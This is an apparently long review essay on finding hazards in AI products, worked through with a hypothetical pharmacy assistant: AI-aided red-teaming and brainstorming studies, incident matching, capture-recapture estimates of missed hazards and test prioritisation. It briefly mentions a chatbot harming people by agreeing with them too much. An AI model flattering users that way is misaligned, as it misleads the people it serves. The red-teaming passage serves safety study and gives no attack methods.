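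With the AI's help, the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5 and covered 3.1 kinds of product instead of 2.5, though the number of kinds of failure they targeted hardly changed. But the class as a whole tried every kind of attack and found every kind of failure both with and without the AI.

Few product teams have 71 testers, so individual breadth still matters. Without help, a typical kind of attack occurred to 10 of the 71 students. With help, the figure was about 21. If the members of a team think independently, the chance that at least one of five people tries a given kind of attack is:

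**Chance = 1 − (1 − share of people who try it)⁵**

That gives about 53% without help and 84% with it. The real gain would be smaller if all five people followed the same suggestions, because they would no longer be thinking independently. A team could reduce this problem by having some members work without the tool.

The students' average success rate was also higher with help (14.2% of attacks) than without it (4.0%). But the students decided whether their own attacks had worked, and in the AI condition they could see the flags and draft reports. Some of the increase could therefore reflect a change in their judgement rather than better attacks.

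All these experiments used models that are now well behind the best available. Wang and colleagues used PaLM 2, Govers and colleagues GPT-4.1, and Park and colleagues Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning turned off. A current model would probably suggest more useful hazards, especially for specialised products such as kidney allocation. But it could also write a more convincing draft, which might make people less likely to look for what is missing.

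### Lessons from other products' incidents

A past incident is useful to a new team only if the same thing could happen to its product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tried to predict which incidents carry over. They collected 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products and had GPT-4o describe each one under the same eight headings, including its technology, field of use, users and type of output. They then trained a small model to score how relevant an incident is to a product:

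**Relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜ × text similarity + b)**

Each m is 1 if the product and incident match under a heading and 0 if they do not. Each β is a weight learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. RiskLens shows the team the five highest-scoring incidents. For each one, a language model writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product and suggests safeguards.

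For an email marketing tool, the trained model picked an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method, which compared only the wording of the descriptions, picked one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. GPT-4o judged 246 pairs like this and preferred the trained model's choice in 86.2% of them.

GPT-4o had also produced the relevance scores used for training, so this test partly measures whether the model learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. After a study with users, Tang and colleagues added 13 headings and retrained the model, which then won 91.4% of comparisons. They had also changed the judging criteria to reflect those users' concerns, so the higher figure does not show that the recommendations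 improved.

The weights create a more serious problem for the pharmacy. Suppose the collection includes two hypothetical incidents, one in which a hospital chatbot invented a dose and another in which a grocery service kept delivering cancelled items because its software read an old copy of each order. The grocery incident is the one that could warn the team about stopped medicines. But in the expanded model, matching technology and field of use add 0.791 + 0.823 = 1.614 to the total before the final conversion, while a matching cause of failure adds only 0.356. All else being equal, the hospital incident would rank well above the grocery incident. The team could work around this by also searching for incidents by cause across all industries.

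In the user study, 21 people with AI experience drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, explored RiskLens, and then revised their plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. The study had no comparison group, and nobody else rated the plans. People who spend an hour or more thinking about a plan would probably prefer their second version even without using RiskLens.

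The participants' objections to the recommendations are more informative than their ratings. One pointed out that an incident involving data collected without permission might not apply to a company that already obtains informed consent. Others asked which country's laws applied and whether vulnerable people were affected. A team can likewise ask what allowed any incident it finds, whether those conditions exist in its own product, and what would prevent the failure. Even if an existing safeguard would prevent it, the team has learned why it must keep that safeguard.

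### Anchoring and the order of work

A team that reads a model's suggestions first may stay close to them, as the students in the causes-of-death study stayed close to the number they started from. Six students in Park and colleagues' study described something like this without being asked directly. One noticed writing prompts in "a similar style" after trying some of the AI's. But 24 students said the suggestions led them to attacks they might not have imagined. One student said the suggestions were helpful when no ideas came to mind and less useful otherwise.

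Copying a tool's method can be useful. Several Farsight users adopted its sequence of uses, people and harms, which they could then apply to other products. Copying a tool's suggestions is more likely to narrow the search for hazards.

Finished drafts may influence people more than suggestions do. The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. When the AI flagged a failure, they recorded the same category of failure 96% of the time. They apparently did not accept every flag, since the AI flagged 275 exchanges and they counted only 51 attacks as successful. Still, one student admitted spending little time thinking about the AI-assisted reports.

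*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that starting from an AI's draft can make a safety analysis worse even when everything in the draft is correct. It describes four ways this could happen. A draft organised around wrong answers makes it harder to think of wrong orders. Checking the draft takes time that engineers could have spent looking for gaps. An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the AI left out may doubt that it is real. And a manager who sees a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

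Siddique combines these effects in a formula. Let a be the share of hazards the AI finds, h the share a person would find alone, and t the fraction of normal working time that remains:

**Share found = a + (1 − a) × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × t × h**

In Siddique's example, three numbers represent the first three effects. The AI finds 65% of the hazards, a person working alone finds 85%, and the schedule shrinks to 60% of its normal length. The person and the AI together then find only 68%. If the person instead lists hazards first and then asks the AI for gaps, they find 90%.

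None of these values comes from an experiment. Siddique calls them illustrative and asks other researchers to measure them. The comparison also cuts the working time only for the team that starts with the AI's draft. Applying the same cut to every arrangement gives a different picture:

| Way of working | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts, then a person reviews | 70% | 68% |
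| Person lists hazards, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% | 67% |

Working first without AI is much better when a team has its full time. On the shorter schedule, the order hardly matters, and using AI in either order beats a person working alone. Siddique's plausible reason for treating the teams differently is that managers are tempted to cut the schedule when drafts come quickly. But this means starting without AI protects a team only if the team also keeps its full hours.

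The most relevant study of people that Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants. AI help lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment dates from 2023 and tested consulting tasks, not hazard analyses.

The brainstorming groups preferred to come up with ideas themselves before using the AI. An early version of Govers and colleagues' tool posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, and participants called it intrusive and "patronising". The final version waited until someone asked, and groups mostly turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. One participant noticed that the group became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short.

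None of these experiments compared people who saw suggestions early with people who saw the same suggestions late, so the case for thinking first rests on the anchoring reports and on what participants preferred. Still, the precaution takes little time. The pharmacy team could spend 20 minutes writing down hazards separately, then compare their lists before opening the tool. The lists would also show which hazards came from people, which would help the team notice later if everyone had stopped contributing.

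### Duplicates and far-fetched suggestions

A model can produce hundreds of suggestions in a few minutes, and someone has to read them. Siddique cites a 2025 test in which four language models tried to carry out a HAZOP, and only 19–37% of the scenarios they produced were valid. In another test, about half of the unsafe instructions ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA needed expert correction. Newer models probably do better, but repetition would remain a problem even if every entry were valid. Hong and colleagues, for example, had to merge most of the hazards they listed for their trail assistant.

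People can remove much of this material. In the Farsight experiment, participants kept only the suggestions they agreed with and would report to colleagues. The researchers removed duplicates, and seven people experienced in responsible AI rated how likely and severe the remaining harms were. On average, the harms from Farsight users were rated about as likely and severe as those from people who used the guide.

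The raters hardly agreed with each other, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality between the longer and shorter lists. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three of them rated the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

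Govers and colleagues got more consistent ratings from people who worked in law or AI engineering. The risks that groups with AI listed for the companion chatbot were slightly more plausible, at 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.56. For kidney allocation, plausibility was about the same. So the longer lists in this study do not seem to have been full of implausible risks.

How plausible a hazard seems is a poor measure of whether it will later prove relevant. Raters judge a hazard partly by how easily they can imagine it, and the same habit makes hazard lists short. A rater in 2024 might have given a low score to the idea that a chatbot could cause harm by agreeing with people too much. A team that deletes every hazard its members find hard to believe could remove the ones it most needs.

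Far-fetched suggestions can also lead to better ones. Farsight generated a scenario in which scammers used a maths tutor to explain complex investment schemes to victims. Some participants found this unrealistic, while others said such ideas helped them think beyond obvious uses. The pharmacy team could keep doubtful entries on a separate page and ask a pharmacist to review them before deleting any.

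Long lists can also be emotionally taxing. One Farsight user felt anxious after learning about misuses they could do little to prevent. Another warned that people have an "empathy quota" and might use it up on the wrong problems. Farsight did not suggest safeguards during the experiment, and several participants asked for them.

### Users, domain workers and lay participants

A language model works from the description it receives. If nobody on the pharmacy team knows that the doctor's surgery sends its changes only on Fridays, the description will not include it. The model might still suggest that prescription records could be out of date, but only someone who knows the schedule, such as a receptionist at the surgery, could tell the team that they are out of date for up to a week.

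CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, a short essay by the computer scientist Kristian Hammond, recommends asking potential users to write scenarios about a product, some with good outcomes and some with bad. For example, a company that makes tools for journalists would ask journalists, who know what their work requires and what would damage it. The essay argues that companies often say they could not have anticipated everything and use this as an excuse for not trying. It offers no data on how well asking users for scenarios works.

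The pharmacy could give a one-page description of the assistant to a receptionist, a courier, a customer who takes six medicines and a daughter who orders for her father. Each would write one paragraph about a day when the assistant helped and one about a day when it caused trouble. Such stories include details that a list of categories leaves out, such as who opens the package and what they assume when they see the old tablets. The team would then identify the hazards in the stories and ask the writers whether it had understood them correctly.

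Hammond also suggests changing an assumption about the business and seeing what follows. For example, the team could ask whether the pharmacy chain would still want the assistant to remind customers to reorder if it earned a fixed monthly fee instead of a payment for each order. If not, the team should consider whether the reminders lead people to stockpile medicines they do not need.

*ECHO*, by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, uses scenarios in the opposite direction, with researchers writing them and participants judging what harm could follow. Each scenario describes one kind of bias in a particular setting. The bias might come from training data that leaves out part of the population, or from people using a system for something it was not designed to do. A language model judges the same scenarios. The answers go into a grid that shows which harms people associate with each bias and who would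 suffer them.

Tantalaki and colleagues tried this method for disease diagnosis and hiring, and found that the links between biases and harms varied with the setting. The grid records what people think could happen, not what has happened. Because the harm categories come from a published taxonomy, the method is probably better at showing that a known kind of harm affects someone the team forgot than at finding a new kind of harm.

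They argue for including laypeople because experts can be biased too, and may overlook consequences that people meet in everyday life. Background also limits what people see. One Farsight participant realised they had been thinking from "a very American-centric point of view" and had not considered that a government might use the software to monitor people's phones. Someone from a country where that happens might have thought of it.

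This is a good reason to ask outsiders, but it does not show how many hazards they would add to an expert's list. Laypeople can also miss the same hazard. Customers see the assistant's replies and the package at the door, so they might describe rude answers and late deliveries but never think of the record behind them. The receptionist knows about the record but may never have used the assistant. A team that can do only a few interviews would probably learn more from people at different points in the process than from a larger group of customers.

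## Judging whether a list is complete and choosing what to test

After its workshops, taxonomies and interviews, the pharmacy team might have a list of 50 hazards. Running out of ideas is weak evidence that none are left. For better evidence, the team can ask a second team to do the same work separately, then compare the two lists.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and checking how many in the next catch have tags. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this method, known as capture-recapture, to hazard lists. One team's hazards serve as the tagged animals and the other team's as the second catch. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards and have k in common:

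**Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / k**

Suppose one pharmacy team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are 60 in total. The two teams have listed 50 different hazards between them, so about 10 are missing.

The estimate is too low when both teams find the same hazards easy to spot. Suppose the assistant really has 100 hazards. Each team finds 80% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 obscure ones, so each lists 45. They share about 32.5 on average, which gives an estimate of 62. The teams would think they had missed about 5 hazards when they had missed more than 42. If nobody on either team knows that the surgery sends its changes only on Fridays, the resulting hazard has no effect on the estimate.

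Running the same language model twice can be an extreme case of this. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) tested models from five vendors on STPA and found that thoroughness varied more than threefold between vendors. Repeat runs of the same model usually varied little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave identical results each time. Two identical lists of 40 hazards produce an estimated total of 40, which suggests nothing is missing.

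Inconsistent wording, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If the person comparing the pharmacy lists fails to recognise 5 of the 20 shared hazards, k falls to 15 and the estimate rises from 60 to 80. Caseley and colleagues give an example in which one company's "human error" corresponded to three entries on another's list, including inadequate training. The estimate can also be too high if the teams have different specialities and so tend to find different hazards.

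### How much two lists overlap

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, compared the two English hospital teams that analysed the use of two antibiotics. Each team had seven members and met four times for 90 minutes. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and their top five did not overlap. The team with a laboratory manager treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. The other team, which had four pharmacists, included a pharmacy review twice.

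*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service where pharmacists manage patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Five people spent two hours on a structured "what if" discussion, and another five with similar jobs spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. Both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the work.

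Caseley and colleagues studied two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) reports a study in which two teams of pharmacists at a Sri Lankan hospital analysed how they dispensed medicines.

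| Subject | First list | Second list | Shared | Found by either team | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| Warfarin service | 61 | 72 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 |
| Military equipment, midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| Military equipment, end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| Dispensing | 34 | 32 | 24 | 42 | 45 |

The warfarin estimate comes from Potts and colleagues, who used a slightly adjusted formula and counted each partial match as half a match. The simple formula would give about 151 if partial matches were counted in full and about 266 if they were ignored. The dispensing figures also depend on how shared failures are counted. Anjalee and colleagues write that the teams identified 48 and 42 failures and that 69 of these 90 were common to both, but their table shows only 42 different failures. Treating the 69 as about 34 shared pairs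 would raise the estimate from 45 to almost 60.

In the first two studies, each team found only about a third of what the other found. The contractors did much better: by the end, each had found at least 85% of the other's hazards. They had dedicated safety engineers and more time to revise their lists. However, a different auditor made the second comparison, and more generous matching could explain part of the improvement. The Sri Lankan teams' lists also overlapped a lot, but their members came from one department, had the same facilitator and had attended the same safety workshop. The overlap could mean that they found nearly everything or that they missed the same hazards.

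Both lists in the warfarin study had serious gaps. They largely omitted communication with other services, especially family doctors, although earlier investigations had identified it as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or injuries from needles. The diagram they worked from covered only what the service directly controlled. Still, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

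*Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process* (Turner, 2019) suggests examining each boundary twice, once from each side. The pharmacy team could ask how a late update from the surgery affects the assistant, then ask the surgery's staff what happens at their end when the assistant places an order. Asking both sides would help even if the team never calculated an estimate.

### Checking lists against incidents

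Incident reports offer a way to check a list without relying on a second team. Shebl and colleagues found that the two antibiotic teams had listed the kinds of failure behind 13 of 22 reported incidents, or 59%. The capture-recapture estimate implies a similar figure, 56% of all failures, but the match may be luck because seven of the nine missed incidents involved omitted doses. Incident reports are also incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records.

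Caseley and colleagues also describe experiments by Suokas, in which HAZOP found 89% of the hazards it was designed to look for but only 71% of those in accident reports. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, say that studies done after incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

Judging a method by past incidents can make it seem worse than it is, because safeguards prevent some of the accidents that analysts foresaw. Suppose a HAZOP finds 80 of 100 equally likely accident scenarios, and safeguards prevent three-quarters of those 80. The accidents that still happen come from 20 listed scenarios and 20 unlisted ones. An investigator would conclude that the HAZOP had found 50% of the scenarios, when it had found 80%.

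Three of the four comparisons of lists concern medicines, so they are fairly relevant to the pharmacy assistant's ordering service. They are less relevant to its conversations, which have no fixed steps for two teams to analyse. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls listing every possible harm from AI systems "intractable". Capture-recapture for AI agents is at an early stage. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete activity logs, but with synthetic data.

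A list does not have to be complete to cover most failures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that a few recurring patterns account for most language-model failures, and proposes that the number of known patterns grows ever more slowly as people observe more failures. Nobody has tested this proposed slowdown by counting new patterns as failures accumulate in a single deployment. Even if the paper is right, the rare patterns could include the most harmful ones.

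### Stating the chance that a hazard is missing

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on food safety and animal welfare, has its experts say how complete they think a hazard list is. For Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Killing for purposes other than slaughter*, the subject was how farms kill poultry, for example to control disease. The experts listed 29 hazards to the birds' welfare and made separate judgements about omissions and false entries:

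- They were 90–95% certain that they had identified the main and most common hazards within their chosen scope.
- They were 95–99% certain that at least one hazard was missing if they considered practices worldwide.
- They were 95–99% certain that the listed hazards really occur, with one exception. They were only 33–66% certain about gases expanding inside birds during low-pressure stunning, because they lacked data and field experience.

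*Welfare of pigs during killing for purposes other than slaughter* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020), a similar assessment, lists 28 hazards. The experts were again 95–99% certain that at least one was missing, and explained that nobody had documented every variation in how farms kill pigs.

An AI team could do this in an afternoon. The pharmacy team might write that it is 70–80% certain its list includes the main hazards of repeat orders by adults writing in English, that it is 95–99% certain at least one hazard is missing, and that it has no basis for a figure about children. The first statement is the most useful, because the second would be true of almost any team's list.

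These percentages are expert judgements, and experts can be badly overconfident, as the engineers who predicted the embankment's failure were. But a company can check its teams' past estimates. If teams claim 90% certainty before 20 launches and later find that eight of their lists missed a major hazard, managers should stop trusting the 90% figure. The percentages should also affect the budget, because a warning alone did little in the fault-tree experiments.

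### The case for a narrow goal

There are strong arguments for concentrating on a few severe harms, even though a team could take all this as a reason to keep adding hazards.

The best one comes from the arithmetic of testing. Suppose a dangerous fault appears in one of every 1,000 conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in N independent test conversations is:

**Chance of seeing the fault = 1 − 0.999ᴺ**

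With 3,000 conversations devoted to this fault, the chance of detecting it is 95%. If the team divides those conversations equally among 30 hazards, each gets 100, and the chance falls to less than 10%. The team would then have 30 passed tests but very little evidence about any of the hazards. Dividing the tests this way would be a serious mistake for a harm that could kill thousands of people.

Staff time is also limited. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) estimate from published healthcare studies that an FMEA takes 96 hours of professionals' time (*Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, quoted in Westgard, 2012, *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*). At that rate, analysing 20 product features would take one person about a year.

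A short list also makes it clearer who is responsible. If three blocking evaluations each have a named owner, everyone knows who must act when one fails. With 300 evaluations, managers may get used to granting exceptions. Long lists can also turn into form-filling. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), on industrial hazard reviews, criticizes a "check the box" mentality that persists even though reviews miss hazards. Software can make this worse. In an analysis in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, all 156 unsafe instructions have a linked hazard and a safety requirement. The software creates these links by design, so the table would look just as complete if the analysis had missed a major hazard.

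*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky wants separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair, rather than "safety" for both, because people should think about different problems differently. Albergotti adds that the US workplace safety agency would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Combining such aims could also draw work on weapons risks into political fights over diversity.

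### What a narrow goal still requires

Most of these arguments are about testing and responsibility. They are good reasons not to test 30 hazards badly, but they don't help a team decide which hazard should get the 3,000 conversations. To choose well, someone has to consider the alternatives. Turner argues that this search is worth doing well because safety work is cheapest early in a design, but accepts that searching eventually has diminishing returns.

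A team also can't assume that it will think of the worst hazards first. None of the 12 hazards that the warfarin group rated most serious in its FMEA fully matched one on the other group's list, and seven had no match. This is also a reason not to rely on a long list's ratings, since another group might have rated the same hazards differently.

Yudkowsky is right that extinction and unfair loans need different expertise, but a company can assign them to separate teams and still keep a record of both. The US workplace safety agency can leave out discrimination because another agency handles it. If a company's safety team leaves out unequal answers in a customer's second language, someone else in the company needs the authority to test for them and delay the launch.

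Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that "AI safety" had always been a broad term and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. This answers the claim that the term was broadened only recently, but not Yudkowsky's claim that separate names would be more useful.

### A cheap first screening

A team can get much of the benefit of both approaches by listing a broad range of hazards with little effort on each, then testing only a few in depth. Turner describes a "pure" identification study, in which people stop discussing a hazard as soon as they have described what could happen. A team can reasonably choose to rate hazards or design safeguards during the study, but this leaves less time and attention for finding other hazards.

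Hospitals have narrowed long lists in this way. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes one hospital that reduced 378 possible failures to 18 it would not accept, and another that reduced 184 to 42. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, includes a study that found 102 risks in "what if" sessions. The top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk. That total is based on people's estimates of the risks they listed, so it excludes any risks they missed.

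For the second stage, the pharmacy team can compare what a test would save with what it would cost. Let q be the chance that the assistant has a particular fault, L the loss if the team releases it with that fault, d the share of that loss that the test and any resulting fix would prevent, and c their cost:

**Net benefit of a test = q × L × d − c**

These invented figures are in thousands of pounds.

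| Fault | q | L | d | Expected saving | c | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders a stopped medicine | 0.3 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 480 | 40 | 440 |
| Gives worse answers in a second language | 0.5 | 100 | 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Explains how to extract a drug | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Makes a tasteless joke | 0.2 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5 | −3.2 |

The language fault would do only a tenth as much damage as the extraction instructions, but testing for it is so cheap that the test has a higher net benefit. With a budget of 42, the team should test for the stopped medicine and the language fault. If the extraction instructions would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the net benefit of testing for them would rise from 15 to 420, and the team should find the money for that test.

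Uncertainty matters most when it could change the decision. Suppose the team thinks customers might become emotionally dependent on the assistant. The loss would be 1,000, a full study would cost 30, and the study and any changes that followed would prevent half the loss. The team thinks q, the probability of the loss, is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.21. The study would prevent an expected loss of 5 if q is 0.01 and 105 if it is 0.21. Running it immediately would have an average net benefit of 55 − 30 = 25.

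Suppose a small pilot costing 3 could reliably show which figure is right. Half the time the team would stop there, and half the time it would run the full study and gain 75. The average net benefit would be 37.5 − 3 = 34.5, so the pilot is worth its cost. If the full study cost only 4, it would be worth running whichever figure was right, and the pilot would waste money. Teams should run very cheap tests without a pilot and save pilots for expensive ones.

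In practice, a team will rarely know q this well. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes estimating failure probabilities in AI systems as an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. People also disagree about severity. The two contractors in Caseley and colleagues' study gave different severities to 12 of their 35 shared hazards, and for two of these, one chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between their designs, such as one using more toxic materials, could explain some of the disagreements, but a team would have to ask to find out.

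The pharmacy team should therefore try the lowest and highest plausible figures before it sets a hazard aside. If the high figures would justify a test, the team should at least run a pilot or talk to someone who knows more. It should not drop a hazard that one member considers deadly just because another member rated it optimistically.

### Hazards the team sets aside

Teams should record hazards that seem out of scope and review them regularly, as Potts and colleagues recommend. The warfarin group that used FMEA discussed how well patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it did not fit the method. The final list included only a narrower entry about new doses, although earlier work had identified patients' understanding as a central safety issue.

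*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, shows how to do this. The experts gave a low rating to the risk that AI systems themselves could suffer harm. The researchers left this risk out of their figures because their categories covered harm to people and institutions, but they published the data separately and warned readers not to conclude that it was unimportant.

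For the pharmacy, one line per hazard would be enough. For emotional dependence, the team might write that it did not test for this hazard because most conversations last less than two minutes, and that it will reconsider if customers begin returning daily without ordering anything. Someone who later sees that pattern in the usage data will know that it could be a sign of emotional dependence.

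## Organisational practice before and after launch

A note explaining why a team set a hazard aside is useful only if someone is assigned to reread it. Every other method of finding hazards also needs scheduled time and someone with the authority to act on the result. The first chance to act comes before anyone writes code.

### Screening the concept

A team's first decision is whether to build the product at all. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to spot ideas that need better performance than AI can realistically deliver. It starts from a grid by Yildirim and colleagues, which places an idea according to how much expertise the task takes and how well the AI must perform to be useful. For example, a voicemail transcript is useful even with some wrong words, while a court transcript has to be almost perfect.

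To add the risk of harm, Saxena and colleagues studied 774 cases of AI use, 261 of them harmful, and drew up seven grids. Each grid plots one factor against another, such as how often errors will occur against how bad they will be. The pharmacy team could use the grids to compare its ordering assistant with one that only reminds customers when a prescription is due. The answers here are invented.

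| Subject of the grid | Assistant that orders | Assistant that reminds |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Must match the doctor's latest decision almost every time | Useful even if some reminders are wrong |
| Unequal performance | Could misread customers writing in a second language | Sends the same translated message to everyone |
| Cost of errors | Could injure someone | Usually a wasted phone call |
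| Data quality | Records up to a week old | Records up to a week old |
| Missing information | Anything the doctor has changed since Friday | Anything the doctor has changed since Friday |
| Expectation of errors | Customers expect a pharmacy to be right | Customers expect a pharmacy to be right |
| Detecting and fixing errors | The pharmacist sees the same old record | The customer talks to the pharmacist before ordering |

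The team could use the row on missing information to identify the problem of the stopped medicine before building anything. It could then choose the reminder, or keep the ordering assistant and first arrange for the surgery to send changes daily.

Saxena and colleagues tried the grids on six cases, in pairs. One pair comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses public records to predict which children will enter foster care. Its first system scores calls to a child welfare hotline, and a high score leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. A later system, Hello Baby, offers voluntary help to families with newborns. Both rely on patchy administrative data, but a wrong prediction from Hello Baby mostly means an unnecessary offer of help. Saxena and colleagues say the county turned to this safer approach only after the first system had done harm.

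The researchers filled in the grids after they knew how these products had turned out, so the cases show that the grids can explain a failure, not that a team would have predicted it. The researchers also left out deliberate misuse, which developers already tend to overlook. The result also depends on a guess about performance, which can soon be out of date. In 2025, Saxena and colleagues thought that working out the order of the Star Wars films needed an understanding of time "beyond LLM capabilities", but current models can do it easily. A team that rejects an idea because of weak performance should look at it again when the models improve, but it has no reason to expect a better model to help if it rejected the idea because the doctor's decision is missing from the data.

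### Writing hazards down before the meeting

Once a team has chosen a concept, it usually meets to list what could go wrong. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that talking in a group is a poor way to produce many ideas. In *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?*, Taylor, Berry and Block (1958) compared groups of four students with sets of four who worked alone. The sets who worked alone produced almost twice as many ideas as the groups, not counting duplicates.

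In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) examined why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone. They counted 22 earlier experiments, and in 18 of them people working alone did better. People in groups might put in less effort, fear criticism, or lose ideas while they wait to speak. Waiting was the main problem. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms, and lights showed them when someone else was talking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced far fewer ideas, even when they could not hear what the others said.

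Five people who share a 30-minute meeting equally get six minutes each to speak, but if they write alone, each has the full 30 minutes to list hazards. Writing can also bring out hazards that someone knows about but would rather not mention in front of a manager, especially if the lists are anonymous.

These experiments used tasks such as attracting more tourists to the United States and mostly measured how many ideas people produced, so they don't show that people working alone find the most dangerous hazards. People also have to talk to each other to find some hazards, because no single person knows enough to see them. A receptionist knows that the surgery sends its changes on Fridays, and an engineer knows that the assistant orders immediately, but neither fact is alarming until someone puts them together. The team could therefore start by writing separate lists, then read every entry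 aloud and discuss how the entries combine. They could wait to use any AI tool until people have finished their own lists.

### The pre-mortem and the 30% claim

In a pre-mortem, the team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces the failure, everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons, and then they take turns reading them out. The pharmacy's product manager might say, "It's next March and we have withdrawn the assistant. What happened?" The exercise makes criticism part of the job, so it should help most when people have kept doubts to themselves.

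For *Back to the Future* (1989), Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, then examined how many reasons they gave and what kind. They varied whether an event lay in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or only possible. Certainty, rather than timing, affected the explanations, which were longer and included more specific happenings when people took the outcome as a fact. The study did not measure whether the reasons were correct. Klein's article nevertheless says the research found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and articles about pre-mortems often repeat that figure.

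This is a good reason to say "the assistant has failed" rather than "the assistant might fail", but it is not evidence that 30% more of the reasons will be right.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested something closer to a real pre-mortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. People assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and those who held a pre-mortem lost more confidence in it than those who used other methods, such as listing pros and cons. That is probably useful, since teams tend to be overconfident. But people can lose confidence in a plan for the wrong reasons, and the experiment could not show whether participants identified the plan's real weaknesses.

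Availability bias can also limit a pre-mortem. When asked to imagine a disaster, the pharmacy team may think only of hackers or a newspaper scandal. The leader could run a second round that rules out the obvious answers, asking the team to explain how a customer ended up in hospital even though nobody attacked the assistant and it was never rude.

### Owners, written reasons and the power to delay

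By the time a team decides whether to launch, the more common danger is that it knows about a hazard and has done nothing. Some of the IBM developers, for example, left a risk alone because they saw it as someone else's job. Each entry in a hazard list should therefore name a person rather than a department, because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. The named person either arranges a test or writes down why there won't be one.

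A written reason is useful only if someone could later find it to be false. "Low risk" could be written beside any hazard, and the thousands of model cards that still contain an unanswered question about risks show how carelessly people can treat a required field. "The pharmacist will notice a stopped medicine" is much better because a colleague can check it with a pharmacist, who will say that the order screen shows the same record.

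Even a conscientious owner may be unable to fix the problem. The engineer who owns the stopped-medicine hazard can't make a doctor's surgery send its changes every day. The product manager will get the credit for the launch, so has a reason not to wait. Someone outside the product team therefore needs the power to delay a release.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. Seven months later, it released the GPT-4o update despite the testers' doubts. OpenAI had described the committee as reviewing major releases, so an update to a model's personality may not have reached it. The power to delay a release helps only if the people who hold it hear about problems, so testers need to be able to contact them directly.

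The evidence for these arrangements comes mostly from accounts of failures, such as Uber's lack of a safety manager. I know of no experiment comparing teams with and without them.

 

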